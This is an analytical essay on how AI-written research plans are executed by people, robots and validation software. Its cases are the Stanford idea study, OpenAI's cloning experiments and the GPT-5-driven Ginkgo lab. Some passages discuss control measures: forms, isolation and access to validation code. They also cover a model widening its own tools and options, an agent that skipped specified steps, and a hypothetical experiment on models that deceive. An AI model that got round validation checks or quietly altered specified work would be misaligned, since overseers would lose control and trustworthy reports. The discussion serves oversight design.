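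The same test appears to contain an execution error. With the defence switched on, GPT-4o answered 9,952 of the prompts, but the paper reports 10,907 safe answers and 45 unsafe ones, a total that is 1,000 too high. The total for the other model, Llama, is 300 too high. The error may be only in the safe counts, in which case the conclusion still holds. Reviewers gave the project a respectable 6.3 for soundness, so peer review can't be relied on to keep such errors out of a predictor's training data.

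### Why the AI plans lost more

Random assignment supports the causal claim that giving a researcher an AI plan instead of a human one led to a larger fall in scores. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 dropped out, but nearly all for personal reasons. Random assignment can't show which part of the plan was responsible, because the study didn't separate the effects of the idea, the write-up and any repairs the write-up required.

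Si and colleagues mostly blame the ideas, which they think were weaker than they looked. People reading a plan tend to assume that it will work, and one reviewer admitted that the verdict depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. People reading a finished paper can see the results, and they also notice missing baselines and high computing costs. But the human plans faced the same closer scrutiny and their scores fell far less, so scrutiny can explain the gap only if the AI plans had more weaknesses.

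Infeasible specifications are harder to rule out. Si and colleagues repeated the comparison without the six AI plans whose human evaluation had been dropped, and the gap in overall scores changed only from 1.35 points to 1.38. This check covers only one of the eight kinds of repair.

If executors repaired the AI plans more, the repairs probably helped, since a project that depends on a nonexistent dataset fails unless the executor finds a way around the problem. Plans followed to the letter would likely have scored even lower. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how research ideas develop, interprets the study as showing that the gap came from the ideas and the judges, not from executors' changes. That seems too strong. Executors made about as many changes to each kind of plan, but the changes may have had different effects.

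Lack of skill is a less likely explanation. The researchers who carried out AI plans were slightly more familiar with their topics than the other group, and reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good. Those with AI plans spent less time on their projects, 94 hours against 113, perhaps because the plans required less work or perhaps because the researchers became discouraged.

Each plan had only one executor, so nobody can separate the effect of the idea from the effect of its execution in a single project. The overall score of Differential Confidence Mapping, an AI plan for correcting overconfident models, fell from 5.3 to 2.3. The plan was to map which questions a model is more or less confident about, then "develop a method" for using the map to correct its confidence on new questions. That method is the central part of the project, but the plan offers only a suggestion for it.

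The executor came up with a formula that subtracts e^(−α*d*) from the model's confidence, where *d* is the distance from the new question to the nearest point on the map and α is about 1,000. At a distance of 0.01 the correction is about 0.00005, so the formula has almost no effect unless a question is extremely close to a point on the map. It also lowers confidence most for questions closest to regions that the executor's paper calls trusted, which seems backwards. The low score could therefore be due to the idea or the formula, and a second executor working independently from the same plan would have helped to show which. The case also looks uncomfortably close to the one that Si and colleagues excluded for vagueness.

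Luck in the first round of scoring probably accounts for part of the gap as well. Across all 49 plans in each group, reviewers had expected the AI plans to be only slightly more effective, at 5.48 against 5.10. Among the plans that were later executed, the averages were 6.00 and 4.83. The executed AI plans had apparently happened to receive generous scores and the executed human plans harsh ones, and noisy scores that start high tend to fall the second time even if nothing else changes. If those departures from the average were all luck, they would explain up to 0.8 of the 1.83-point gap in effectiveness, but only about 0.1 of the 1.04-point gap in novelty. Comparing changes in scores instead of raw scores removes differences in the quality of the ideas, but not this kind of luck.

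The AI plans also came from a model that is now more than two years old. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that ideas from nine newer models are still narrow. Between 47% and 64% of them aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of those in published papers. They did not carry out the ideas, so the study does not show whether the drop after execution has shrunk.

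### Following a flawed plan or repairing it

Suppose the predictor recommends experiment X, the fine-tuning comparison worth 0.53 bits, but the specification calls for a panel of human graders that the laboratory can't afford. An executor who follows the plan exactly will train the models and then stop at the grading, having spent the money and gained no information. Other flaws would let the experiment finish but leave it just as uninformative, such as test questions that give neither model a reason to deceive.

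If an executor repairs the plan by using a language model as the grader, the result comes from a different experiment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the language model makes so many grading mistakes that the chance of a positive result is 0.7 under the imitation theory and 0.3 under the approval theory. The repaired experiment is then worth 0.12 bits. Experiment Y was worth 0.39, so the laboratory should probably have dropped X and run Y. The executor can't know this without going back to the predictor for a new estimate.

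The laboratory can do more harm if it records the result under the original specification. A negative result would then leave the imitation theory at 10%, when the right figure for the experiment it actually ran is 30%.

Literal execution is a good test of how well a model writes plans, because a skilled executor who quietly fixes the flaws also hides them. The same issue arises with AI-written cloning protocols in the laboratory. Repairing the plan is usually better for deciding between two theories, provided that the executor reports the changes to the predictor.

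Even then, executors need to know which repairs they can make without asking. Si and colleagues let executors change experimental details but not the method. That rule suits a study of whether methods work, but it doesn't suit a predictor, because a new metric can change the probability of every result without changing the method. A better rule would let executors make any repair that doesn't affect those probabilities, such as restarting a crashed job from the same point, and have them send any other change back to the predictor for a new estimate before the run.

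### Keeping a log of deviations

The executors working for Si and colleagues wrote simple lists of their deviations from the specifications. A fuller log would record what was specified, what the executor did instead, why, and whether anyone had already seen results. The timing matters because an executor who picks a metric after seeing the scores may pick one that happens to look good.

The immediate use of a log is to interpret the result. If the executor ran *x*′ instead of the specified experiment *x*, the predictor should use P(*y* | *T*, *x*′) in place of P(*y* | *T*, *x*).

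Over many projects, the logs would also teach the predictor how executors behave. It could learn P(*x*′ | *x*), the chance that handing over specification *x* leads to experiment *x*′, and use it to forecast what a laboratory will find:

P(*y* | *T*, *x*) = Σ P(*x*′ | *x*) × P(*y* | *T*, *x*′)

The sum is over the versions that the executor might run, assuming the executor's choice doesn't depend on which theory is true. Suppose executors run X as written 60% of the time and substitute the cheaper grader otherwise. The experiment is worth 0.32 bits if nobody records which version they ran and 0.37 bits if someone does, so keeping a log adds about 0.05 bits per run for very little work.

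A predictor trained on such logs would give lower scores to specifications that executors usually have to rewrite. If a plan called for recruiting hundreds of native speakers, its score would partly reflect the automatic evaluation that executors were likely to run instead. Consequence-invariant training allows this, as long as nobody rewards the predictor for plans that run smoothly. Si and colleagues suggest instead using experimental results as rewards to train the model that writes the ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes an automated attempt at this, but a laboratory could not train a Scientist AI that way without violating consequence invariance.

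A log can also be wrong. The lists in the study recorded the changes executors intended to make, which sometimes differed from the changes they made. Adaptive Contextual Pruning was an AI plan for summarising long documents by discarding parts that are no longer relevant. The plan had three baselines, one of which retrieved passages by matching keywords, and the executor listed a fourth as an addition, which retrieved them by meaning. The finished paper reports neither retrieval baseline. It does include a baseline that was not in the plan, in which the model reads the whole document. A predictor that relied on the list would wrongly conclude that the method had been compared with both retrieval baselines.

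For AI experiments, software can catch much of this by comparing the specification with the settings and data that each job actually loaded. This check would be especially useful when the executor is an AI agent. The agent that Si and colleagues tried in 2024 wrote code that ran, but it often skipped or altered steps in the methods it was supposed to test. The software's records would count as observations, while any reasons the executor gave for a change would count as claims. A person would have to look for deviations that leave no trace in a settings file, such as a grader applying a looser definition of deception than the specification intended.

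## People and a robot following the same AI-written cloning protocols

The researchers in the Stanford study could repair a plan that didn't work. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, describes an experiment in which the executors had almost no such freedom. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine laboratory procedure, scientists carried them out, and the results went back to the model. A robot also ran one of the modified protocols, so human and robot execution can be compared directly.

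The procedure was molecular cloning, which biologists use to copy a piece of DNA. In the first step, assembly, enzymes join the piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. In the second, transformation, bacteria take up the plasmid, and each bacterium that does so grows into a visible colony. A more efficient procedure gives more colonies from the same amount of DNA. The test used a harmless gene for a fluorescent protein in a common plasmid and started from a commercial kit. Cloning suits this kind of study because a round takes only a day or two and success can be measured by the number of colonies.

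### Five rounds with fixed prompts

In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the assembly step. Scientists ran them, counted the colonies and compared each count with the standard procedure's. The best results went into the next prompt. Versions that needed a reagent the laboratory didn't have on hand moved to a later round. OpenAI used standard prompts throughout and allowed no human input beyond clarifying questions, so that it could credit any new idea to the model.

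The five rounds included 44 assembly reactions, each measured once. The transformation step had a single round of 13 versions, each also measured once. The best candidates then went through three repeat experiments. The winning assembly version produced 2.6 times as many colonies as the standard procedure, and the winning transformation version produced 36 times as many. Together they produced 79 times as many, compared with about 94 times if the gains had multiplied perfectly. Sequencing confirmed that the colonies contained the right DNA.

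Most of the gain therefore came from the transformation step, where GPT-5 suggested a simple change in how to handle the cells and was given no data. The five rounds of feedback contributed only the factor of 2.6. A laboratory would have got most of the benefit by asking the model once and testing its suggestions.

OpenAI notes that the improvements are specific to its setup and doesn't expect the new assembly method to replace the standard one for most uses. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), Miles Wang of OpenAI called the result a novel improvement but not a foundational breakthrough.

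### Why the best results shrank

The scientists retested the eight best assembly reactions over a wider range of DNA dilutions before choosing one. Many showed smaller gains than before. The strongest was a reaction from the fifth round, which performed as well as it had the first time.

We should expect some shrinkage after picking winners from single measurements. Suppose ten versions of a protocol are equally good, and each measurement is the true value plus random error. Each measurement has a 6.7% chance of landing more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the chance that none of the ten does is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. This means that half the time, the best of ten identical options looks at least 1.5 standard deviations better than average. Its expected lead is 1.54 standard deviations, and a second measurement should on average show no lead.

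The lead that chance gives the best of several useless options grows slowly with the number of options. It is about 1.7 standard deviations for 13 options and 2.2 for 44, and the top eight of 44 would average 1.4. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the error in its screen, but if an error of one standard deviation multiplied the measured gain in colonies by 1.4, the best of 44 useless changes would appear to double the yield.

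Options differ in quality, so the highest scorers usually lead partly because they are better and partly by luck. If the true differences between options are spread as widely as the measurement errors, about half of a measured lead over the average should disappear on retesting.

OpenAI also offers a biological explanation. Many of the high scorers belonged to one family of reactions that seemed very sensitive to the state of the cells and the handling of the DNA. These reactions occasionally produced an unusually high score, and one such score was enough to carry the whole family into the next round. This fits the statistics, because picking the highest score favours options with erratic results. If five steady options and five with errors twice as large are all equally good on average, the top score will come from the erratic group nearly four times in five.

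Repeat experiments support the 79-fold gain, so luck can't account for it. But the measured gain for the winning assembly reaction could be slightly too high if the scientists used the same retest both to choose that reaction and to measure its gain. With eight equally good candidates and three repeats each, chance would be expected to raise the winner's average above its true value by about 0.8 of a single measurement's standard deviation.

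Lucky results could do more harm inside the loop, because GPT-5 received the best results of each round and built its next proposals on them. Retesting the top three reactions twice in each round would have added 30 runs to the 44, which seems worthwhile when each round depends on the one before. The model would also have done better with the poor results in its prompt, since the best results alone aren't enough to judge how noisy an experiment is.

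The random seed plays the same role in AI research. If a laboratory trains ten variants of a model with one seed each, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between seeds, the top-scoring variant will score about 3 points above the average even if all ten are equally good.

### The same protocol in human and robot hands

The companies Red Queen Bio and Robot on Rails built a robot that carries out cloning protocols written in plain English. They had it run the standard procedure side by side with R8, the best AI-modified protocol from the first round. People also ran both protocols.

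R8 produced 2.39 times as many colonies as the standard procedure when people ran both, and 2.13 times as many when the robot did, or 89% of the human gain. But the robot's absolute colony counts were about ten times lower, so the robot running R8 produced only about a fifth to a quarter as many colonies as a person running the standard procedure. The robot therefore worked well for testing whether R8 beats the standard procedure, but poorly for producing a large collection of clones.

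Dividing by a baseline explains how both can be true. Let *g* be the yield of a protocol in ideal hands, and *a* the fraction that a given executor achieves. The measured gain is

(*a* × *g*(R8)) / (*a* × *g*(standard)) = *g*(R8) / *g*(standard)

The executor's fraction, whether it is 1 or 0.1, cancels only if the baseline comes from the same executor. Dividing the robot's R8 count by the human baseline would have made R8 appear to perform very poorly.

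It also works only if *a* is the same for both protocols. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) names silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups as persistent problems in biological experiments, and these need not affect both protocols equally. The colony counts below are invented, for a protocol whose true gain is 2.4:

| Executor and fault | Standard | Modified | Measured gain |
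|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no fault | 100 | 240 | 2.4 |
| Robot loses nine colonies in ten | 10 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Same robot, five stray colonies on every plate | 15 | 29 | 1.9 |
| Same robot, a third of the modified protocol's colonies lost in an extra handling step | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Same robot, cells lose half their strength between the two runs | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Same robot, labels swapped | 24 | 10 | 0.4 |

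Running both protocols at the same time, as the robot did, largely prevents the drift in the fifth row. The extra handling step in the fourth row is more worrying for AI-modified protocols, because the modified step is often the one the executor does badly. OpenAI reports a robot comparison only for R8. The change behind the 36-fold gain requires extra handling of cells that biologists generally consider fragile, so a robot that handles them roughly might lose much of that gain even with a perfect baseline.

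Low counts also make the ratio less certain. With 100 and 240 colonies, random variation in the counts alone gives the gain a standard error of about 12%. With 10 and 24 colonies, it is about 38%, or roughly 0.9 on a gain of 2.4. OpenAI gives neither the counts behind its two ratios nor the number of repeats, so both the gap between 2.39 and 2.13 and their rough agreement could easily be due to chance. R8 was also the top scorer in its round, so if the human figure of 2.39 is the original screening result, it probably reflects some luck that didn't carry over to the robot's new run.

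OpenAI reports that people and the robot ranked the protocols similarly, but this is weak evidence because the ranking covered only two protocols, and random results would match it half the time. Running all eight finalists on the robot would have been a much better test.

The same arithmetic applies to the deception experiment. Suppose the two copies of the model deceive in 14% and 9% of their answers, and the grader misses half of all deception. The recorded rates are then 7% and 4.5%. The ratio between them is unchanged, but the gap has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 2.5. If the researchers had fixed a margin of 3 points in advance, the grader would have turned a positive result into a negative one, despite grading both copies the same way. A grader who wrongly adds 4 points to each rate leaves the gap intact but lowers the ratio from 1.56 to 1.38. A shared baseline therefore helps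 only if the researchers know whether their executor's errors multiply the result or add to it.

### The language model inside the robot

The robot was not a narrow tool, because a language model determined which actions the English text called for. This model was separate from the one that wrote the protocol. A vision system located the tubes and plates, and a path planner worked out the movements.

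Protocols need interpreting. According to *ProtoAct* (2026), biologists write them for trained colleagues and often leave routine operations and conditions unstated. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that different people may carry out the same protocol differently because of these omissions. They also warn that code can run without errors and still carry out a scientifically invalid experiment.

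Li and colleagues planted one error in each of 2,000 biological protocols and asked language models to find and repair it. For ambiguous instructions, such as "an appropriate amount" where the original gave a volume, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27 out of 100 for its repairs, and the system that Li and colleagues built for the task scored 35. Other language models scored the repairs and experts checked a sample, but nobody tested the repairs in a laboratory. The results still suggest that a model translating a vague protocol will often guess wrongly. If the model doesn't record its guesses, the laboratory may not know that it ran a different experiment from the one specified.

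A language model can play a smaller part in controlling a robot. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a model to convert each English protocol into a structured list of steps, and fixed rules to turn that list into robot commands. "Wash four times" becomes 34 commands, and the same list always gives the same commands. The model can still misread the protocol, but it can't invent a movement. On 30 protocols from commercial kit manuals, GPT-5 scored 0.998 out of 1 for accuracy and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.069. Kit manuals are probably easier to translate than a new protocol written by GPT-5.

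Choi and colleagues also had a second model check each translation and send faulty ones back. Weak translators improved a lot when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the checker, some from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8, but they hardly improved when GPT-5 was, because it accepted faulty translations too readily. This matters for the proposal to have a second instance of the Scientist AI check the first, because a model that is excellent at a task may still be poor at catching other models' mistakes in it.

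In the comparison of executors, a misreading by the robot's translator would cancel out if it affected both protocols equally, as any constant fault would, but not if it affected a step found only in R8. OpenAI doesn't report how often the translator made either kind of mistake.

### People as the model's hands

In OpenAI's study, GPT-5 had a goal, since its prompts asked for a more efficient procedure, and it saw the results of its earlier proposals. This formed a closed loop in which the scientists gave GPT-5 its means of acting on the world. Having people do the pipetting resembled the arrangement in the Scientist AI proposal and let them stop the loop in any round, but it didn't make GPT-5 a predictor.

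Safety in this study depended mainly on decisions people made before the loop began. OpenAI chose a benign system and limited the scope of the task. A scientist who noticed something dangerous could presumably have refused to run it, but the study didn't test this. Someone following instructions line by line may well miss the danger, particularly if it comes from combining steps that are harmless on their own. Checking a design is a separate job from carrying it out, and in a later study OpenAI gave part of the checking to software.

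The strict rules made the results easier to interpret. In the Stanford study it was unclear how much of a project's quality came from the executor's repairs, whereas here the ideas clearly came from GPT-5. Clarifying questions are a small exception, because asking whether a step is really meant to come first can hint at a mistake in the model's protocol.

The drawback was that the scientists could not use their own judgement inside the loop. A researcher in charge of the project would probably have repeated a surprising result before building four more rounds on it. People also had to go outside the loop to find out why the new assembly method worked. GPT-5's version added two proteins and changed the heating schedule, so the gain might have come from the heating alone. The scientists tested the method with each protein by itself, and both times it did worse than the standard procedure, while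 the two proteins together did better. By the standards of the Scientist AI proposal, this was the most informative experiment in the study because it separated competing explanations. A loop that rewards high colony counts is unlikely to generate a test that will probably lower them.

Results also depend on who or what carries out the protocol. OpenAI suspects that the robot's tenfold loss came partly from failing to reproduce the nuances of manual cell handling, which no protocol spells out. AI advice may not easily make up for missing skill in people either. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a trial in which language models had no large effect on novices' laboratory performance, though there were signs of modest help with tasks that depend on unwritten know-how. A predictor trained on the results of Red Queen Bio's scientists would overestimate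 how well beginners would do.

The executors also had a stake in the outcome. OpenAI had led Red Queen Bio's $15 million seed round, announced in November 2025, a month before the study appeared, according to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026). That isn't evidence of anything improper, and a 79-fold difference is hard to produce by counting colonies generously. For gains as small as 2.39 and 2.13, it would be worth having an outside laboratory repeat the work and having someone count the colonies without knowing which plate is which.

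## A robotic laboratory that accepts designs only in a fixed format

The robot in OpenAI's cloning study relied on a language model to interpret its instructions, and the model could misinterpret them. OpenAI's next laboratory study did not use a language model for this step. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (February 2026), connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 filled in a form, software checked the form, and machines ran the designs that passed. GPT-5 could not give the robots instructions in English or write code for them.

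The task was to make a protein cheaply without living cells. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, starts with an extract of broken-up bacteria, which contains the machinery for building proteins. The laboratory adds DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a light reading shows how much there is.

As in the cloning study, GPT-5 had a goal and was not acting as a predictor. The goal here was a lower cost per gram. The laboratory, however, is a good example of a narrow tool.

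### From form to measurement

Each design covered one plastic plate with 384 wells. GPT-5 returned a structured data file that listed 78 mixtures, with four wells for each, and gave the volume of every chemical in nanolitres (billionths of a litre). The published code, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, includes a sample mixture with 17 entries, among them 2,900 nanolitres of potassium glutamate, 1,200 of ribose and 600 of water. The entries total 11,000 nanolitres, or 11 microlitres, which is the volume the laboratory left for GPT-5's choices in a 20-microlitre reaction. The machines normally filled the other 9 microlitres with the same amounts of buffer, DNA and extract in every reaction.

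Software then validated the file with Pydantic, a library for the programming language Python that tests whether data match a declared structure. It checked:

- the layout of the plate, including the columns reserved for protein samples of known concentration;
- the number and position of the controls;
- the number of replicates, meaning wells with the same mixture;
- the volume of each chemical, against the permitted amounts;
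- whether each chemical was on the list of available reagents.

GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed, because not all of them passed.

Ginkgo's control software turned each valid file into instructions for the instruments. Ginkgo's staff had written the protocols, and GPT-5's file supplied the volumes. One machine dispensed the chemicals using sound waves, others added the DNA and extract, and robotic arms and a track carried the plate between them. After a 30-second shake, a plate reader checked that the extract and the protein samples were in place. The plate then spent about 20 hours at 30°C before a final reading. Software converted that reading into grams of protein per litre, and the yields went back to GPT-5. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse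 the data and propose new experiments.

Specification fidelity was high for the volumes but lower for the incubation. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, while others got 6 hours with shaking, depending on which instrument was free. Either change could affect the yield, and the laboratory started giving GPT-5 the actual incubation times only after running 242 plates. A training cluster can cause the same problem in AI research if it moves jobs to different hardware or cuts them short when demand is high. The log of deviations therefore has to include settings that the form leaves out.

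### What the check missed

The validation was meant to stop what OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls "paper experiments", designs that look plausible in text but that a robot can't carry out. It seems to have worked well. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates they ran.

In one of them, GPT-5 changed the buffer volume, which should have been fixed at 2 microlitres, to make room for more of the other chemicals, and the reactions ended up larger than 20 microlitres. In a slightly different account of what is apparently the same incident, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that GPT-5 had just received new reagents, tried to fit in as many as possible, and set the volume of water to a negative number. A rule that only adds up volumes would accept 12.5 microlitres of chemicals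 and −1.5 of water as a total of 11. Technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume than specified. The team then updated the validation to prevent the error from recurring.

The other flaw came from code that GPT-5 wrote to convert nanolitres to microlitres. The code divided by a million instead of a thousand, and the resulting plate had only glucose and ribose instead of the full set of chemicals. The plate passed the check, ran as specified and made no protein. The rules evidently didn't require a mixture to contain what the reaction needs.

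The failure rate of two in 480 is for GPT-5 and the validation software together, because it excludes designs that the software rejected. It also counts only flaws that became obvious afterwards, so it could miss a plate that satisfied every rule and ran perfectly but produced no useful information.

Confounding is harder still to notice. In the final step, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for mixtures without it. The medians with and without adenosine were 0.279 and 0.138. But GPT-5 chose each mixture as a whole, so the mixtures with spermidine may also have had better amounts of everything else, and the same good mixtures may account for both differences. The confidence intervals are narrow (0.248 to 0.259 for spermidine), but they don't account for this confounding. Smith and colleagues say that GPT-5's interpretations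 need further experiments, and the mixture with the lowest cost in the study contains neither chemical. A plate with 39 pairs of mixtures, with each pair identical except for spermidine, would measure spermidine's effect much better. The validation software would accept either that plate or a badly confounded one.

In the first three steps, Smith and colleagues also had a language model, acting as a principal investigator, score the merit of the valid designs and help select which ones to run. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. The team dropped the scoring in the next two steps, and costs kept falling. Like the reviewers' scores in the Stanford study, this gives little reason to trust judgements of a plan on paper, though it wasn't a controlled test.

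### Where the saving came from

In six steps over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 distinct mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram. The previous record, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, was $698.

The robots did the screening, but the final figure of $422 a gram comes from reactions that staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where the best mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre. On the robots' 384-well plates, the same mixture yielded 0.29 grams per litre, which would put the cost at about $4,400 a gram. Smith and colleagues think the difference is probably due to oxygen, which reaches the reaction more easily in tubes.

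The $698 figure also comes from tubes, but from Jewett's published results, so two laboratories with different extracts produced the two numbers. The cloning study showed the value of a baseline from the same executor, and the headline comparison doesn't have one. Some of the saving survives this objection, because

cost per gram = cost per litre of reaction ÷ grams of protein per litre

Jewett's recipe cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams, while GPT-5's cost about $1,283 a litre and yielded 3.04 grams. At Jewett's yield, GPT-5's recipe would have cut the cost per gram by 23%, to about $535. The rest of the 40% reduction depends on comparing yields between laboratories.

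GPT-5 was only partly responsible even for the lower cost per litre. The chemicals account for about $65 of the $393 saved per litre. Nearly all of the rest came from using less extract and DNA, which make up more than 90% of the total cost. The laboratory normally fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 deserves some credit for finding mixtures that worked well with less extract and DNA, but staff apparently made the decision to use less, which saved the most money per litre.

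Staff also made the measurements good enough to learn from. On some early plates, the standard deviation between replicates was more than 40% of the average, and GPT-5 noted this in the notebook entries it wrote alongside its designs. Staff diluted several stock solutions so the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The median variation fell to 17%.

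With four wells per mixture, reducing the standard deviation from 40% to 17% reduces the standard error of the average from 20% to 8.5%. To get the same precision from repetition alone, the laboratory would have needed 22 wells per mixture, leaving room for 14 mixtures on a plate instead of 78. The equivalent in AI research might be fixing an inconsistent grader before running more random seeds.

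The saving may not carry over to other proteins. The team tried one of the top mixtures on twelve others, and only six appeared on a standard gel test. In *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty says "you get what you screen for". Buntz points out that Ginkgo sells the robotic equipment used in the study.

### How GPT-5 gained more tools

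Smith and colleagues number the steps from 0, so Step 3 is the fourth:

| Step | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 designs from its training alone; staff improve the stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Yields from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, a computer, analysis software, Jewett's paper and fuller laboratory records; more chemicals; new DNA template and better extract |
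| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs by a rubric that experts wrote |

(The mixtures in the table add up to 28,008, about 1,500 fewer than the total that Smith and colleagues give.)

Performance jumped in Step 3, but nobody can say which change was responsible. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, stresses that the new tools and the better materials arrived together. The team could have divided the 48 plates into four groups of twelve, one for each combination of tools or no tools and old or new materials. They would have made somewhat less progress on price, the stated goal, but they would have learned how much the tools contributed.

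There is some evidence that GPT-5 contributed ideas of its own. Before it had access to Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing an expensive set of chemical building blocks with a cheaper one, a change that was central to Jewett's record. But Buntz reports that Jewett considers the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own and finds it hard to know how much his published work helped.

Jewett also objected that the robots had allowed about 30,000 experiments, while his students could do only 1,231 by hand. According to 张's September 2026 Chinese news article, *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计*, this objection led Ginkgo to plan a contest in which the same robots would run recipes from human teams and from OpenAI's agents. Entrants would choose from a fixed list of chemicals and could add up to ten of their own. This contest would be a fairer test of who designs better experiments.

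For safety, the more interesting change in Step 3 is that GPT-5, which had only been able to return a file, could search the web and run code by the end of it. The robots were the same, and every design still had to go through the form. Each addition had a practical purpose, since analysing thousands of results is easier with a computer and a scientist would naturally read the leading paper. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, GPT-5's affordances had grown considerably, although nobody had set out to build a more powerful agent. A safety review from Step 0 would have been out of date by Step 3, because it would have assessed a model with no internet connection.

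GPT-5 also received the validation code. A model that can test its designs before submitting them should waste fewer attempts, but it can also try variations until one passes, which makes gaps in the rules easier to find. Nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5 did this, but a laboratory working with a less trusted model might prefer to keep the final check private.

The notebook entries were another way around the form, because they were free text and people acted on them. GPT-5 suggested so many new chemicals in these entries that staff asked for a ranked list, bought the ones they could find and added them to the form. In effect, GPT-5 widened its own options by asking. That was harmless with buffers and sugars, and people made the decision. But adding an entry to the form affects every later design, so it deserves a more careful review than any single design does.

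Smith and colleagues note that the laboratory can now produce enough data to train a model by rewarding it for good results, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

### Forms and free code in AI research

A form limits a recommendation to combinations of settings that people have already approved. Here is an invented one for the deception experiment:

| Entry | What the form accepts |
|---|---|
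| Base model | One of 3 small models, in a fixed version |
| Training data, for each copy | One of 40 reviewed files |
| Learning rate, for each copy | 0.00001, 0.00003 or 0.0001 |
| Number of dialogues | 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 |
| Random seeds | 3, 5 or 10 |
| Test questions | One of 6 reviewed sets |

A design might ask for the second copy to have internet access during the test, so that it can look up facts to make its lies more convincing. The form has no entry for internet access, so the software rejects the design without anyone having to work out whether it is dangerous. The software would also reject a harmless request for a forty-first data file.

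Suppose a design trains the first copy on ordinary dialogues at a learning rate of 0.00001 and the second on dialogues with lying characters at 0.0001. Every entry is valid, but the experiment is bad because a higher learning rate changes a model more, which could make the second copy deceive more often whichever theory is true. If the chance of a positive result were 0.95 under the imitation theory and 0.7 under the approval theory, the experiment would be worth 0.09 bits, compared with 0.53 for experiment X.

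The laboratory could add a rule that the two copies may differ only in their training data, just as the team in Boston added a rule after the plate with too much liquid. But the rule wouldn't help if the dialogues with liars were also longer, because it allows any difference within the training data. The predictor's information-gain estimator might catch the problem if it has details of the data and accurate information about how length affects a model. The form limits which experiments the laboratory will run, and the estimator complements it by assessing whether they are worth running.

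This small form allows about 3.1 million designs. People can't read them all, but they can review the three models, 40 data files and six sets of questions that make them up. Reviewing the parts is enough if safe parts can't combine into something dangerous, and that assumption is plausible here. It would be less plausible if the form let each job start from the model that the previous job had trained, because a long chain of jobs could then produce a model that nobody had reviewed.

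Free-form code has no such list to review. A training script can do anything that the account running it can do, including reading other people's files, sending data out or editing the program that grades the results. Reviewers have to work out what each new script would do, and no general method can do this for every possible program. Free-form code therefore leaves much more opportunity for the harmful specifications discussed earlier than a short list of settings does.

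A laboratory can instead run the code on an isolated machine with no network connection and few permissions. If the isolation holds, this limits the damage even when nobody understands the script, but it doesn't stop the script from training a dangerous model. Isolation is probably worth having even when designs are submitted through a form, since the software that processes the form can have bugs.

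The main drawback of a form is that it excludes new methods. A form worked well for varying the amounts of known chemicals, and it would also work for comparing datasets or learning rates. But the plans in the Stanford study mostly proposed new ways of prompting a model, which can't be specified by choosing from a list of existing settings. A laboratory could have a person write and review the code for each new method, then add it to the form as another option. That would keep the protection but bring back much of the human work that automation was supposed to save.

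Commercial laboratories also have a reason to accept a wider range of requests. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks launched a service that runs experiments for outside researchers. According to the company's announcement, they can submit a protocol in ordinary language, and an AI agent assesses whether the laboratory can run it. This is much more convenient than submitting a file of volumes in nanolitres, but it brings back the risk that a model will misread the protocol.

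## An automated laboratory whose reported discoveries were disputed

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had to work out what it had made, which is harder than measuring how brightly a known protein glowed, as Ginkgo's robots did. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Other chemists soon argued that none of them was new. A later correction lowered the count to 36 and changed the title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

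The robots were fairly reliable. Over a year and a half, about 3.9% of operations had problems, mostly mechanical ones such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The affected station then stopped until a person fixed it. The dispute is about the software that analysed the results, whose mistakes triggered no such stop.

### How software chose, made and identified the compounds

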